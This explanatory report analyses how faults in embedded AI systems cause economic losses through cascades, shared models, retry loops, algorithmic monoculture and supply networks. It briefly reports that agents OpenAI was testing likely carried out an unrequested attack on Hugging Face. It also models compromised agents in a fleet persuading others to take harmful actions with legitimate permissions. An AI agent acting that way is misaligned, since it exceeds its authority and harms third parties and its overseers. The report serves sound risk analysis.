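# Accidental harm from AI malfunctions: how small faults in embedded systems cause large economic losses

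## What counts as harm from an AI malfunction

A parcel company uses an AI model to read the address on each parcel and choose its depot. The model handles 50,000 parcels a day. After a routine update, it starts to misread one address in 500, but the belts keep running and no alarm sounds. A month later, a clerk notices that the same few towns keep appearing in complaints. By then, about 3,000 parcels have gone to the wrong place, including some with parts that a repair shop needed to finish a job.

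The company is fictional, but it illustrates accidental harm from AI, meaning a loss that an AI system contributes to and no person intended. An AI system here is software that makes predictions or decisions, or writes text, usually after learning patterns from many examples. When such software feeds into a business's orders, payments or deliveries, a mistake in one place can cost money in another. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, warned that even advanced AI tools can fail unpredictably and cripple the larger systems that contain them.

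*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) uses "accident" to mean unintended and harmful behaviour in machine-learning systems, and argues for studying practical faults before speculating about superintelligent machines. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) adds that the developers must have had good intentions and followed reasonable safety practices. That seems too narrow for a study of losses, because a company that skipped its tests did not intend the damage either, and its customers lose just as much money. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a later CSET study, treats intent as a matter of degree. Many cases fall between bad luck and reckless disregard of a foreseeable harm, and Hoffmann classifies doubtful ones as unintentional unless evidence suggests otherwise. On that reading, the subject includes harm from carelessness but not from malice.

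In this report, a fault is the original defect or wrong step, such as a bad file, a wrong prediction or a mistaken command. A failure is the point at which a system stops doing what its users rely on it to do. Grey and Segerie describe how OpenAI researchers working on GPT-2, an early language model, accidentally reversed the sign of the number that rewarded good output. Training ran while the researchers slept and produced a model that wrote fluent and maximally offensive text. The reversed sign was the fault and the offensive model was the failure. Only one training run was spoiled, because the researchers noticed the problem when it ended.

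A latent defect is a fault that does nothing until particular conditions occur together. Safety engineers would count it as a hazard. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from earlier disasters, defines a hazard as a condition that can lead to a loss that has not yet happened.

### Three routes to a loss

The repair shop could have missed its parts for three reasons. The system could malfunction by misreading addresses, as above. A supervisor could also see reports of those errors and dismiss them, which would be a failure of supervision as well. Or the system could work to specification and cause the harm through ordinary use, for example by reading every address correctly but always picking the cheapest depot until that depot ran out of space.

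Hoffmann reached almost the same division by studying more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that depends on journalism. She then checked her categories against a random sample of another 200. Her three unintentional mechanisms are AI failure, failure of human oversight, and integration harm. She includes a case only if the AI system's behaviour is directly linked to the harm, which excludes cases where a company used AI but lost money for other reasons.

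Her example of AI failure that is easiest to value in money comes from Arkansas, where an algorithm set the hours of home care that people with disabilities received under Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme. Many recipients lost hours although their health had not changed. A lawsuit forced the state and the vendor to inspect the software, and they found that it mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and had miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of beneficiaries. The database counts algorithms in general as AI, including this one, which worked from the answers to a questionnaire.

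Hoffmann's example of failed oversight is an English test that immigrants to Britain had to pass. The testing company used voice recognition to find people who sat the test for others, and over three years the software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Two staff members had to agree before a result became invalid. They agreed in more than half of the flagged cases, and the government cancelled visas based on their list. AI was a cause, but anyone who looked at the total should have questioned a rate of 97%. Hoffmann suspects automation bias, the tendency to treat a machine's output as more objective than it is.

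Integration harm can occur even when the system makes no error. Chicago's police installed ShotSpotter, a network that listens for gunfire, and a 2024 evaluation found that it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice the earlier number. Officers then took longer to reach emergency callers, who had no connection with the system, and were less likely to make an arrest. AI tools that correctly find software flaws may also put operators under pressure to install fixes faster than they can test them.

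In Hoffmann's random sample, 89 of the 200 incidents involved an AI failure, more than any other mechanism. These counts are a weak guide to how common each mechanism is, because one incident can involve several and reporters prefer spectacular errors to slow side effects. The database therefore probably undercounts integration harm.

Arnold and Toner had earlier sorted failures by what goes wrong with the system:

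- A failure of robustness occurs when unusual input makes the system malfunction. In their example an engineer at a grid operator accidentally puts simulated data into a live feed, and the data show a huge glut of electricity. Within seconds an electricity company's software shuts down several power stations, and the region goes dark.
- A failure of specification occurs when the system pursues something subtly different from what people wanted. A year later the same company's software chases high prices through a heat wave. Its rule leaves out wear on the machinery, and dozens of turbines break.
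- A failure of assurance occurs when people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. Software that assigns New York's ambulances starts sending them all to a few hospitals in Queens. The dispatchers see it and do nothing, because odd decisions had always turned out well before.

All three stories are invented, though Arnold and Toner modelled most of their scenarios on real incidents. They illustrate the categories well, but they are not evidence of how often such malfunctions happen or how much they cost.

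The two CSET schemes do not line up perfectly, particularly on specification. The turbine software did exactly what its rule required, but it malfunctioned when judged by what the electricity company wanted. A workable test is whether the operator, shown the full result, would call it wrong. The electricity company would, so its broken turbines count as harm from a malfunction. A parcel company that saved money by overloading one depot might be content with the result even if the shops behind the depot bore the losses, and that would be harm from ordinary use. Assurance also overlaps with failed oversight. Hoffmann looks mainly at the people and the pressures on them, while Arnold and Toner look more at systems that run too fast or too opaquely for anyone to supervise.

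### Accident, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object to sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse. They argue that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, either a person abusing the technology or a system behaving unexpectedly, so policy targets that step too. This leaves out structure, meaning the incentives and surroundings in which people decide. Their historical example is the European railway network before the First World War, which ran as designed. On one contested reading, its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and so helped to widen a war that grew largely out of defensive decisions.

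Another case is a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. On this account, the AI detected the danger in time, and a human decision caused the harm. "Accident" may be the wrong word, since anyone who disables a brake can work out that the car becomes less safe.

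In a January 2023 post, *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger called the large majority of existential risk from AI structural, like climate change. He was writing about threats to humanity's survival, so applying his claim to ordinary business losses would require separate evidence.

The objection is right about causes, but the three routes still hold because they describe how a loss comes about, while structure explains why the fault was there and why nobody had time to catch it. Arnold and Toner list competitive pressure among the conditions that make accidents more likely, because a firm afraid of falling behind may cut corners on testing and training. If the parcel company skipped its trial of the update because a rival had just promised next-day delivery, a better address reader would fix only part of the problem. The objection is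 stronger for harm that never takes the form of an incident. Hoffmann excludes such harm from her study and gives AI's energy use as an example.

Accidental harm excludes attacks and deliberate misuse, even where the damage looks the same to the victim. AI agents make this line hard to draw because they take actions, such as running commands, as well as producing text, and may break a rule while pursuing the goal someone gave them. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's own technical report, agents the company was testing likely carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When nobody asked for a break-in, the loss is unintended, so the case is close to a failure of specification. But the victim still has to respond as it would to any intruder, and much of what it needs is ordinary security.

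### Loud and silent failures

If the address model had crashed, the belts would have stopped and someone would have called an engineer within minutes. In *FailureAtlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) call a failure loud if standard monitoring detects it, for instance as an error code or a crashed program. In a silent failure, the system keeps running and returns wrong results without an alarm.

Pandey and Singh study gateways, the software that passes requests from a company's programs to several AI providers. In one of their tests, two processes handled the same conversation at once. Each read the history, added a turn and wrote the history back, and the second copy overwrote the first. Every request still returned a success code. The AI model was answering from an incomplete record but had no defect itself. The testers noticed the problem only because they were also measuring whether answers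 stayed consistent over a long conversation.

The two authors conclude from this and similar cases that the most severe failures are silent. Two of the five failures in their catalogue are silent. Both authors work for a vendor, Metriqual. They also hold that detectability almost entirely determines severity, which comes close to assuming their conclusion.

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classified 19 of 36 public incidents as silent, and these came to light through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. The median time to detection was 2 hours for failures of computing infrastructure and 30 days (720 hours) for failures in the tests meant to catch other failures. The sample is weak evidence. Bajaj labelled the incidents herself, and a second reader checked only 20. Court records and press reports over-represent severe cases, one category is silent by definition, and the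 list includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which involved no AI. A gap between hours and weeks is still plausible. In *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of eight weeks of failures in one working agent system, a person reading the output was the best detector.

Detection time matters because it multiplies everything else. For a silent failure with a steady error rate, the basic sum is:

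loss = error rate × decisions per day × days until someone notices × cost per error

Suppose the parcel company's model gets 0.2% of 50,000 daily addresses wrong. That sends 100 parcels astray each day, or 3,000 if the company takes 30 days to notice. If each costs $40 to find and send again, the company loses $120,000. If 500 similar firms use the same faulty model and take equally long to notice, they lose $60 million in total. These numbers are invented, and real error rates and costs could be ten times higher or lower.

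Reducing any factor in the formula by a given proportion reduces the loss by the same proportion. Noticing the fault after three days saves as much as cutting the error rate from 0.2% to 0.02%, and may well be easier. A very accurate system can still cause large losses because people have little reason to check a model that is right 99.8% of the time.

An obvious failure can cost more than a silent one. Suppose the model crashed instead and stayed down for two hours. Assuming a steady flow of parcels, about 4,200 would be delayed, and the crash would cost more than the month of silent errors if each delay cost more than about $29. A late parcel usually costs less than a lost one, but a delay might cost a hospital waiting for a part far more. The calculation above leaves out that loss because it counts only the parcel company's expenses.

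### When a loss is outsized

The 500 firms in the example each lose money, but no firm's loss causes another's. This is a common-mode failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a component, model or supplier. In a cascade, each failure causes the next. For example, a part sent to the wrong depot arrives late, which stops the repair and keeps the customer's van off the road.

How far a fault spreads depends on what relies on the system. An embedded system is one that other processes call automatically and cannot easily work without. A model is barely embedded if a clerk sees its suggestion and can overrule it, but it is embedded if billing, van schedules and customers' stock orders all read its output directly. Tight coupling means that a connection has so little slack that trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene. A repair shop that keeps a week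 of spare parts has slack, while one that orders each part for the morning it needs it has almost none.

Arnold and Toner expect severe accidents where components depend on one another in opaque ways, where systems act too fast for people to step in, and where one model runs in many places at once. They reason from earlier accidents in AI and other technologies and offer no measurements.

Amplification would supply the measurement. It is the total loss divided by the loss at the place where the fault occurred. If the stray parcels cost the repair shops $480,000 on top of the parcel company's $120,000, the total is $600,000 and the amplification is 5. A value of 1 means that nothing spread. The shops' $480,000 is a spillover, a loss to firms or people that the original fault did not touch directly. (Grey and Segerie use "risk amplifier" for something else, a condition such as a competitive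 race that makes other risks likelier and worse.)

The ratio is easy to compute, but it is also easy to inflate because it depends on where the fault is said to have occurred. If one parcel company is treated as the origin, the $60 million loss has an amplification of 500. But the fault is in the supplier's model, and if the supplier's own loss is $20,000 in refunds, the same event has an amplification of about 3,000. Two studies can report very different figures for the same outage because they used different denominators, so anyone comparing cases has to decide beforehand whose loss to use as the denominator.

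The numerator should include only losses that would not have happened without the fault, which requires an estimate of an ordinary month for comparison. It should also exclude business that was only delayed or went to rivals. Suppose the repair shops made up $300,000 of their lost work the following week and rival shops picked up another $100,000. For the economy as a whole, the spillover falls from $480,000 to $80,000 and the amplification falls from 5 to about 1.7, although the shops that lost customers to rivals still bear that loss.

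"Outsized" also implies a comparison. An amplification of 5 would be unremarkable if a burst pipe or a late lorry at the same company usually produced the same ratio. To show that faults in AI systems spread further than others, an investigator would need the ratios for both AI faults and ordinary faults of similar size at similar firms. Both sets would have to include the faults that stayed small, which seldom appear in newspapers, court records or incident databases.

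## Theory: how one fault becomes many failures

One fault can become many failures through a cascade or through a common-mode failure. A barrier between two firms can stop a cascade, but it does not protect them if both run the same faulty model. Most of the theory of cascades comes from studies of industrial accidents and cloud computing, and much of the theory of common-mode failure comes from finance. Researchers have applied both to AI, so far mostly by analogy.

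### Complexity and coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow set out a theory of why complicated technology fails. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) summarise the theory and apply it to AI in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*. In an ordinary accident, a part breaks and the operators can see which one. In what Perrow called a normal accident, events interact in ways that the operators cannot understand. Systems are prone to this when they combine tight coupling with interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect one another along paths that are hard to follow. Perrow makes the strong claim that any system with both properties will eventually have such an accident. He called these accidents normal because they result from the system's design, although they may be rare.

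A system that is only tightly coupled or only complex is less dangerous than one that is both. A dam or a railway is tightly coupled, but failures spread through it in an order that the staff can foresee. A university is complex, but a problem in one department may take a term to affect another. Nuclear power stations, chemical plants and space missions have both properties. Adding safety equipment can make a system more complex, because the equipment has parts of its own. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings and left the operators more confused. Williams and Yampolskiy conclude that when an AI system makes an error, a bare malfunction signal is easier to act on than a misleading explanation from the system.

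Research on high-reliability organisations starts from the observation that some organisations run hazardous systems for long periods without a major accident. Karl Weick found that they treat safety as a strategic priority, keep backups, train continuously and let people close to a problem decide what to do. Perrow had argued that organisations face a trade-off. As Williams and Yampolskiy describe it, central control makes a system simpler but couples it more tightly, and local control does the reverse. Researchers in this field reply that a strong common culture lets an organisation combine central and local control, because people who share priorities and training can decide locally and still act together.

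The two sides may be talking about different periods. Shrivastava and colleagues, whose reconciliation Williams and Yampolskiy follow, point out that "inevitable" has little practical meaning without a date. An accident that a plant will have once in 10,000 years hardly matters if the plant will close in 40. Reliable organisations can also become less reliable over time. Staff find shortcuts, the shortcuts work, and practice moves away from the written procedure. Nothing goes wrong until an emergency requires close coordination that staff can no longer manage. A good safety record speeds this up by making people complacent. The same thing could happen to clerks who check a parcel company's address model and rarely find a mistake.

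Williams and Yampolskiy apply this to AI by rating the AI together with the system around it. They ask whether a person could step in before a malfunction becomes an accident. That depends on the delay between the AI's output and its effect, how much of the system's state anyone can see, how often anyone looks, and how easily an operator can correct the problem. They then combine coupling and complexity in a grid. Suppose the parcel company's operations are moderately complex. Coupling and accident risk are both low if a clerk reviews each suggestion, and both high if the model is embedded. The grid's most useful feature is that it leaves out the model's error rate, since the same model can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another.

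The ratings are partly subjective. Williams and Yampolskiy concede that finer grades of coupling would be arbitrary, and that a process can look complex to a novice and simple to an expert. In their worked example, they put the worst damage from a robot vacuum cleaner at a few hundred dollars, but had to add a footnote about a similar robot that caught the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free. They also recommend more centralised control around a risky AI component, although centralisation tightens coupling according to the theory they started from. Normal accident theory helps identify systems prone to accidents, but it doesn't estimate how often accidents will happen or how large they will be, which requires a quantitative model.

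### How an overload spreads

A hypothetical service runs on 100 servers that share 8,000 units of load equally. Each server carries 80 units and can handle 120. A latent defect then cuts each server's limit to 100. The defect might be an ordinary bug or a new version of an AI model that takes a fifth longer to answer each request. Nobody notices, because 80 is still well below 100.

Later, 14 servers are down on a day when traffic is 10% higher than usual. The remaining 86 have to share 8,800 units, or 102.3 each. The table shows what happens if any one of the three conditions is missing.

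| Case | Servers running | Total load | Load per server | Limit per server | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 86 | 8,800 | 102.3 | 100 | Overload |
| No latent defect | 86 | 8,800 | 102.3 | 120 | Holds |
| No servers out | 100 | 8,800 | 88.0 | 100 | Holds |
| No extra traffic | 86 | 8,000 | 93.0 | 100 | Holds |

Each condition was necessary for the overload, so no single one can be called the real cause. The 14 missing servers are the easiest to blame because they are visible, but the defect had already reduced the company's spare capacity. At a load of 8,800 units, the company could have lost 26 servers without trouble before the defect and only 12 after it, and no screen would have shown the change.

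What happens next depends on how servers respond to overload. Suppose they crash. The first crash leaves 85 servers carrying 103.5 units each. The load rises to 110 units each when 80 are left, and to 120.5 when 73 are left. That is more than even a server without the defect can carry, so engineers who correct the defect after that point will not stop the collapse.

Now suppose that an overloaded server rejects the excess and keeps running. The 86 servers can handle 8,600 units, so the company loses 200 units, or 2.3% of its traffic, instead of all of it. The fault, the missing servers and the busy day are the same as before, so an investigator can infer little about the size of the loss from the size of the original fault.

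The same arithmetic applies to failover, the automatic transfer of work from an unavailable system to another. If two AI providers of equal capacity each run at 60% and one goes down, failover raises the load on the other to 120% of its capacity. A customer that pays for a second provider is safer against a small outage at the first, but if most customers do the same, a large outage can take both providers down.

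### Overloads that outlast their trigger

A service may fail to recover even after the missing servers are back and the traffic has fallen. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) sets out a framework for such cases. In a metastable failure, a trigger pushes a system into overload and a feedback loop keeps it there after the trigger has gone.

The usual loop consists of retries. A program that gets no answer within a set time sends its request again. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives figures for a service that can handle 300 requests a second and normally receives 280. If a brief slowdown delays the answers, every client resends its request and the load doubles to 560. The service then uses much of its capacity on requests whose senders have stopped waiting, so new answers are also late and those clients resend too. The load stays at 560 even after the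 original slowdown ends.

If every request brings one retry, this service can recover unaided only when the original load is below 150 a second, because twice 150 is 300. Bronson and his co-authors call this state stable. Between 150 and 300 the service is vulnerable, and works well only until something disturbs it. In a simulation in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), the queue at a single server had still not emptied 600 seconds after the load went down, and the server was doing almost no useful work.

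Operators choose the vulnerable state because it is cheap. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache, a store of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, the same database can support 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle, and while it is overloaded it cannot supply the answers that would refill the cache.

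Huang and colleagues also searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them. About 45% had more than one trigger, which fits the server example. The failures most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. At Amazon Web Services, at least 4 of 15 major outages over a decade were metastable. The failures occurred in ordinary cloud software. Their triggers included configuration changes, bugs, load spikes and a power loss, and no AI model appears in any entry.

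The survey cannot show how common such failures are, because companies publish reports mostly about severe outages. Huang and colleagues also had to use their own judgment where a report was vague. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), by employees of a large cloud company, describes these failures as rare and states that existing safeguards prevent or contain the vast majority of cloud failures. These employees have a reason to think well of their safeguards, but they also see the small faults that never reach a public report. The two papers are compatible, because most faults stay small and a few enter a loop that accounts for a large share of the worst outages.

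Bronson and his co-authors regard the loop rather than the trigger as the root cause, because many triggers can lead to the same state. Brooker (2021) calls this uncontroversial on his blog. This view complicates blaming AI for an outage. If an AI agent made a bad configuration change that started a retry storm, AI would have contributed the trigger, but ordinary software would have extended the outage from a few minutes to several hours. An engineer who made the same change would have caused much the same loss.

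### Many firms, one model

A fault in something that everyone uses can cause many failures without a cascade. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish two ways this can happen. Many organisations may depend on a single model, so that one error reaches all of them. Or they may use different models that fail together because the developers trained them on similar data or built them in similar ways. It is much harder for a firm to check whether two suppliers' models have the same blind spot than whether it shares a supplier with its competitors.

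Firms that share an AI model can all fail at once, even if sharing makes no single firm more likely to fail. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten firms fail each year, and a year with 30 failures would be extremely rare. If all the firms depend on one model and fail only when it does, then on average no firm fails in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 fail in the remaining year. The expected number of failures is ten a year in both cases.

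Real cases lie somewhere between these extremes, and a standard formula covers the range. Let *s* be the standard deviation of one firm's loss, a measure of how far the loss typically strays from its average. Let *r* be the correlation between any two firms' losses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they move in lockstep. The variance of the average loss across *n* firms, which is the square of its standard deviation, is:

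s² × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r]

The formula comes from adding every firm's variance and the covariance of every ordered pair of firms, then dividing by n². There are *n* firms but n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so in a large group the pairs account for most of the sum. As firms join, the first term in the brackets shrinks and the second grows towards *r*. Adding firms therefore removes the risk specific to each firm but leaves the shared risk almost unchanged.

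If 1,000 firms each face a loss with standard deviation s, and the losses are unrelated, the standard deviation of the average loss is 0.03s. With a correlation of only 0.1 between the firms' losses, it is 0.32s, ten times as much. The 1,000 firms then spread risk no better than ten independent ones, and adding a million more would hardly help. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises the figure to about 0.10s. The expected loss is the same in all three cases.

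An individual firm faces the same risk whether or not its losses are correlated with those of other firms, so it has no reason of its own to avoid the popular model. For an insurer that covers all 1,000 firms, however, correlation makes total claims vary much more. If each firm's loss has a standard deviation of $120,000, total claims typically vary by about $4 million from year to year when losses are unrelated and by about $38 million when the correlation is 0.1. The formula may understate the risk because a single correlation describes how losses move together on average, and losses that are nearly unrelated in ordinary months could still arrive together in a crisis. Theory also cannot supply *r* for real AI models, so it has to be measured.

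### Monoculture without a malfunction

When many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that algorithmic monoculture can also do harm without a shock like a crop disease. Firms that all adopt the same algorithm can make worse decisions overall, even if that algorithm is more accurate for each firm than the alternative.

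An example simpler than their model shows how this is possible. Two firms screen job applicants. A shared tool would wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, while two separate tools would each wrongly reject 15%. Each firm, considering only its own accuracy, should prefer the shared tool. But a good applicant who applies to both firms is wrongly rejected by both 10% of the time with the shared tool, and only 2.25% of the time with separate tools whose errors are independent, because the separate tools mostly make their mistakes on different people.

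The advantage of separate tools depends mostly on their errors being independent. If the tools tend to reject the same people, the advantage shrinks, and once the correlation between their errors passes about 0.6, the shared tool is better even for an applicant to both firms. Five suppliers whose models all err on the same cases give a market little of the protection that five independent models would.

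This harm comes from ordinary use, since each copy of the tool performs as its makers promised. Nobody at either firm would see an incident to report, and the rejected applicant sees only two refusals that seem unrelated.

### Fleets of AI agents

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) extends the theory from software that only scores applicants to AI agents, which can take actions such as deleting a database. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but they describe the paper as preliminary and the views as their own. They consider a group of agents built on one foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other products adapt, and apply the mathematics that banks use for loans that default together.

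Their main result concerns the average harm per agent in the worst 5% of episodes, which is their measure of risk. In their numerical example, an agent's own mistakes cause 0.15 units of harm on average. In 3 episodes out of 100, a common shock, such as a bad update to the shared model, adds 1 unit to every agent's harm. Expected harm per agent is therefore 0.18. In a large fleet, the individual mistakes average out, but a shock affects every agent at once. Three of the worst five episodes in every 100 contain a shock, so the average harm across those five is 0.6 plus 0.15, or 0.75. Doubling the number of agents does not change that figure. Without the shocks, average harm in the worst 5% of episodes would be close to 0.15, as in the other episodes.

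A separate model describes spread between agents the way epidemiologists describe infection. The size of an outbreak depends on how many others each compromised agent compromises on average. An outbreak stays small if that number is below one, but can take over a large part of the fleet if it is above one. At two, an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 80% of the fleet. Dividing the fleet into 16 isolated groups limits this to about 5%, provided that the outbreak starts in only one group. Accidents usually start in one place, but an attacker could choose several.

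Harm grows when agents respond to one another. If each agent passes on half of what it sees its peers doing, the whole fleet's harm doubles. This scales up ordinary harm as well, so it creates no new bad days by itself. But Nagaraj and Lee show that if agents copy their peers more under stress, a fleet can have a shared risk even when every agent runs a different model. In their example, expected harm is 0.17 and the average in the worst 5% of episodes is 0.29. Using varied models doesn't reduce this risk, because it doesn't come from a shared model.

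A faulty agent may also persuade a working one to take the same harmful step, using the working agent's own legitimate permissions. Suppose each faulty agent compromises an average of 0.8 others through technical connections and another 0.4 through persuasion. The total is then 1.2, and an outbreak can reach 31% of the fleet. An operator who checked only the technical connections would wrongly judge the fleet safe, because 0.8 is below 1.

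The paper's most emphatic conclusion is that only prevention or less sharing, not monitoring, can reduce irreversible harm from a shared cause. This conclusion depends largely on the assumption that review happens after the action. In their chapter on single agents, Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that review can partly replace prevention if reviewers can block some irreversible actions in time. A company that requires a person to approve every deletion doesn't fit the assumption, and Nagaraj and Lee would count that approval as prevention anyway. They may therefore disagree less than it seems with someone who favours monitoring.

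Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that all their numbers are illustrative. Nobody has good data on how often a common shock strikes, how strongly each agent depends on the shared model, or how easily a compromise passes from one agent to another. A supervisor may have seen one fleet-wide event, or none. No experiment has tested the conjecture that agents copy each other more under stress, and if it is false, the result about fleets of different models no longer holds. Nagaraj and Lee cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which unmodified language models followed the crowd less than human finance professionals did, although some began to do so when told to maximise profit.

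The outbreak results also depend on assumptions about the network's shape. Connections are placed at random, and the links through which agents share tools are unrelated to the links through which they talk, though in a real company the two probably overlap. Another assumption is that an agent talked into a harmful act also becomes a source of technical compromise. Without it, 0.8 and 0.4 would not add up to a dangerous 1.2, and the outbreak in the example would not happen.

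The theory is also hard to test, because when many agents fail together, researchers cannot tell from total losses alone whether the agents shared a fault, infected one another or copied one another. Nagaraj and Lee think that separating these explanations will require deliberately varying conditions, such as which agents may communicate. For a single incident, an exact record of which system failed first would also help.

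### The case for sharing

Firms may still be right to use a common model, because it may be better than the alternatives. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, the varied fleet makes individual mistakes at the same rate as the shared one, which favors the varied fleet. Suppose instead that using many different models means using some worse ones, so that the varied fleet's average harm rises to 0.30, with no common shock. Its expected harm is then higher than the shared fleet's (0.30 against 0.18), but its harm in the worst 5% of episodes is much lower (roughly 0.30 against 0.75). A firm that can absorb an occasional bad year should prefer the shared model, but a regulator worried about all firms having that bad year at once might not.

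Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, put an upper limit on the damage that Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan had identified. In a more general version of the earlier model, the best possible arrangement is worth at most twice what firms achieve by choosing for themselves. They call this close to optimal, although it means up to half the possible value can be lost. The result is still reassuring about ordinary decisions because it rules out unlimited losses. However, it concerns the quality of choices in a market and has little bearing on what happens when a model stops working.

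A shared system can also pool information. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) compares firms that each use their own estimate of a job candidate with firms that all use the average of those estimates. Averaging brings all the firms' information into every hiring decision. As the number of estimates grows, the probability that the firms using the average hire only the best candidates approaches 1.

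That conclusion is also sensitive to correlation between the errors. In the paper's simulations, each estimate's error has a standard deviation of 0.5, and averaging 25 independent estimates cuts this to 0.1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1, the variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.18 for the average of 25, and adding more estimates can't bring it below about 0.16. So the pooled system works best when its estimates come from diverse models, which somebody has to keep paying for. The pooling software also becomes a shared component, so a fault in it would reach every firm.

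The other argument for sharing a model is that one repair helps every firm that uses it. In the earlier example, 500 parcel firms lost $60 million because each took 30 days to notice the same misread addresses. If each firm instead had a 1-in-30 chance of noticing on any given day, independently of the others, at least one would almost certainly notice on the first day. If that firm told the supplier and the supplier repaired the shared model at once, the total loss would be about $2 million. If the firms had 500 different faults, each would have to find its own, and the average wait would still be 30 days.

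That is a large advantage, but it depends on conditions that a real market may not meet. The firms may all miss the error for the same reason, or the one that notices may correct its own labels without telling anyone. A quick repair also prevents more of the damage when losses build up slowly, as with stray parcels, than when hundreds of agents carry out a deletion in the same minute. The repair goes to every customer as an update, just as the original fault did, so a supplier that rushes it out untested can send another fault to the same 500 firms.

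## Theory: how a failure at one firm reaches others

Firms that share no software can still suffer from each other's faults because they trade. Economists call the web of firms that buy inputs from one another a production network. They developed the theory of these networks mainly to explain recessions, oil crises and broken supply chains, so it needs some adjustment to fit a software outage.

### Why small suppliers might not matter

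The theory starts from a theorem that Hulten (1978) proved in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*. To a first approximation, a productivity loss at one producer lowers total output as follows:

fall in GDP (%) = (producer's sales ÷ GDP) × productivity loss (%)

A producer's Domar weight, named after the economist Evsey Domar, is its sales divided by GDP. If a software company's sales equal 0.5% of GDP and it becomes 10% less productive, GDP falls by 0.05%.

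The company can deliver the same service by using about 10% more labour and equipment, which the rest of the economy gives up. The cost is therefore about 10% of what customers were already spending on the service, whether they use it to run hospitals or to print posters. This equals the value of the output that the company would otherwise have lost, so the amplification is 1.

Domar weights add to more than 1 when firms buy from one another. Suppose a mill sells $40 of flour to a baker, who sells $100 of bread. GDP is $100, because the price of the bread already includes the flour, but total sales are $140, so the weights add to 1.4. If both firms become 1% less productive, GDP falls by 1.4%, because the baker gets less flour and also makes less bread from each bag. Hulten's rule therefore accounts for trade between firms, but only through their sales.

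Hulten was studying productivity growth, and his proof assumes competitive markets in equilibrium. That assumption fits gradual changes in technology better than a sudden service outage.

### Hubs

Hulten's rule gives the effect of a problem at one producer on total output. In an economy with thousands of producers, good and bad luck might cancel out, leaving total output almost unchanged. *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues, 2012) shows when this happens.

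They considered an economy of *n* sectors with independent shocks (unexpected changes in productivity). In a balanced network, where no sector supplies much more of the economy than the others, the typical swing in total output shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Going from 100 sectors to 10,000 makes the swings ten times smaller. But if one sector supplies all the others, its shocks reach the whole economy, and the swings do not average out however many sectors there are.

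The American economy lies between these extremes. Acemoglu and colleagues used tables of what each industry buys from every other and estimated that the swings shrink more slowly than n^0.15. At that rate, the same hundredfold increase in sectors only halves them. The estimate includes indirect customers, which matters because a supplier with few customers can still reach most of the economy if one of them is a hub. The estimate is for sectors, but Gabaix (2011) had found a similar pattern for individual firms when the largest are big enough.

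The model assumes that each buyer spends a fixed share of its budget on each input, and in that special case Hulten's rule is exact. A hub is dangerous in this model because it sells a great deal, so the result applies to a giant cloud company but not to a small firm whose software thousands of businesses need. The model therefore doesn't explain how a cheap AI service could bring down an economy.

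### When nothing can replace the input

Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, show that Hulten's rule is reliable only for small shocks. They compare Walmart with the American electricity industry. Each had sales of roughly 4% of GDP, so the rule predicts the same damage if either loses most of its output, which few people would believe.

For large shocks, the damage depends on how easily buyers can replace what they have lost. If replacing it is hard, they bid up the price of what is left, its share of spending rises, and each further shortfall reduces output by more than the last. A better approximation averages the Domar weights before and after the shock. Spending on crude oil rose from 1.8% of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979, an average of 4.7%. Baqaee and Farhi put the shortfall in oil at 13%, which gives a loss of 0.61% of world output, against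 0.23% by Hulten's rule. They admit that the 13% is debatable, but the ratio between the two estimates doesn't depend on it. Economists can't apply this correction to an outage of a few hours, because subscription prices don't change that quickly.

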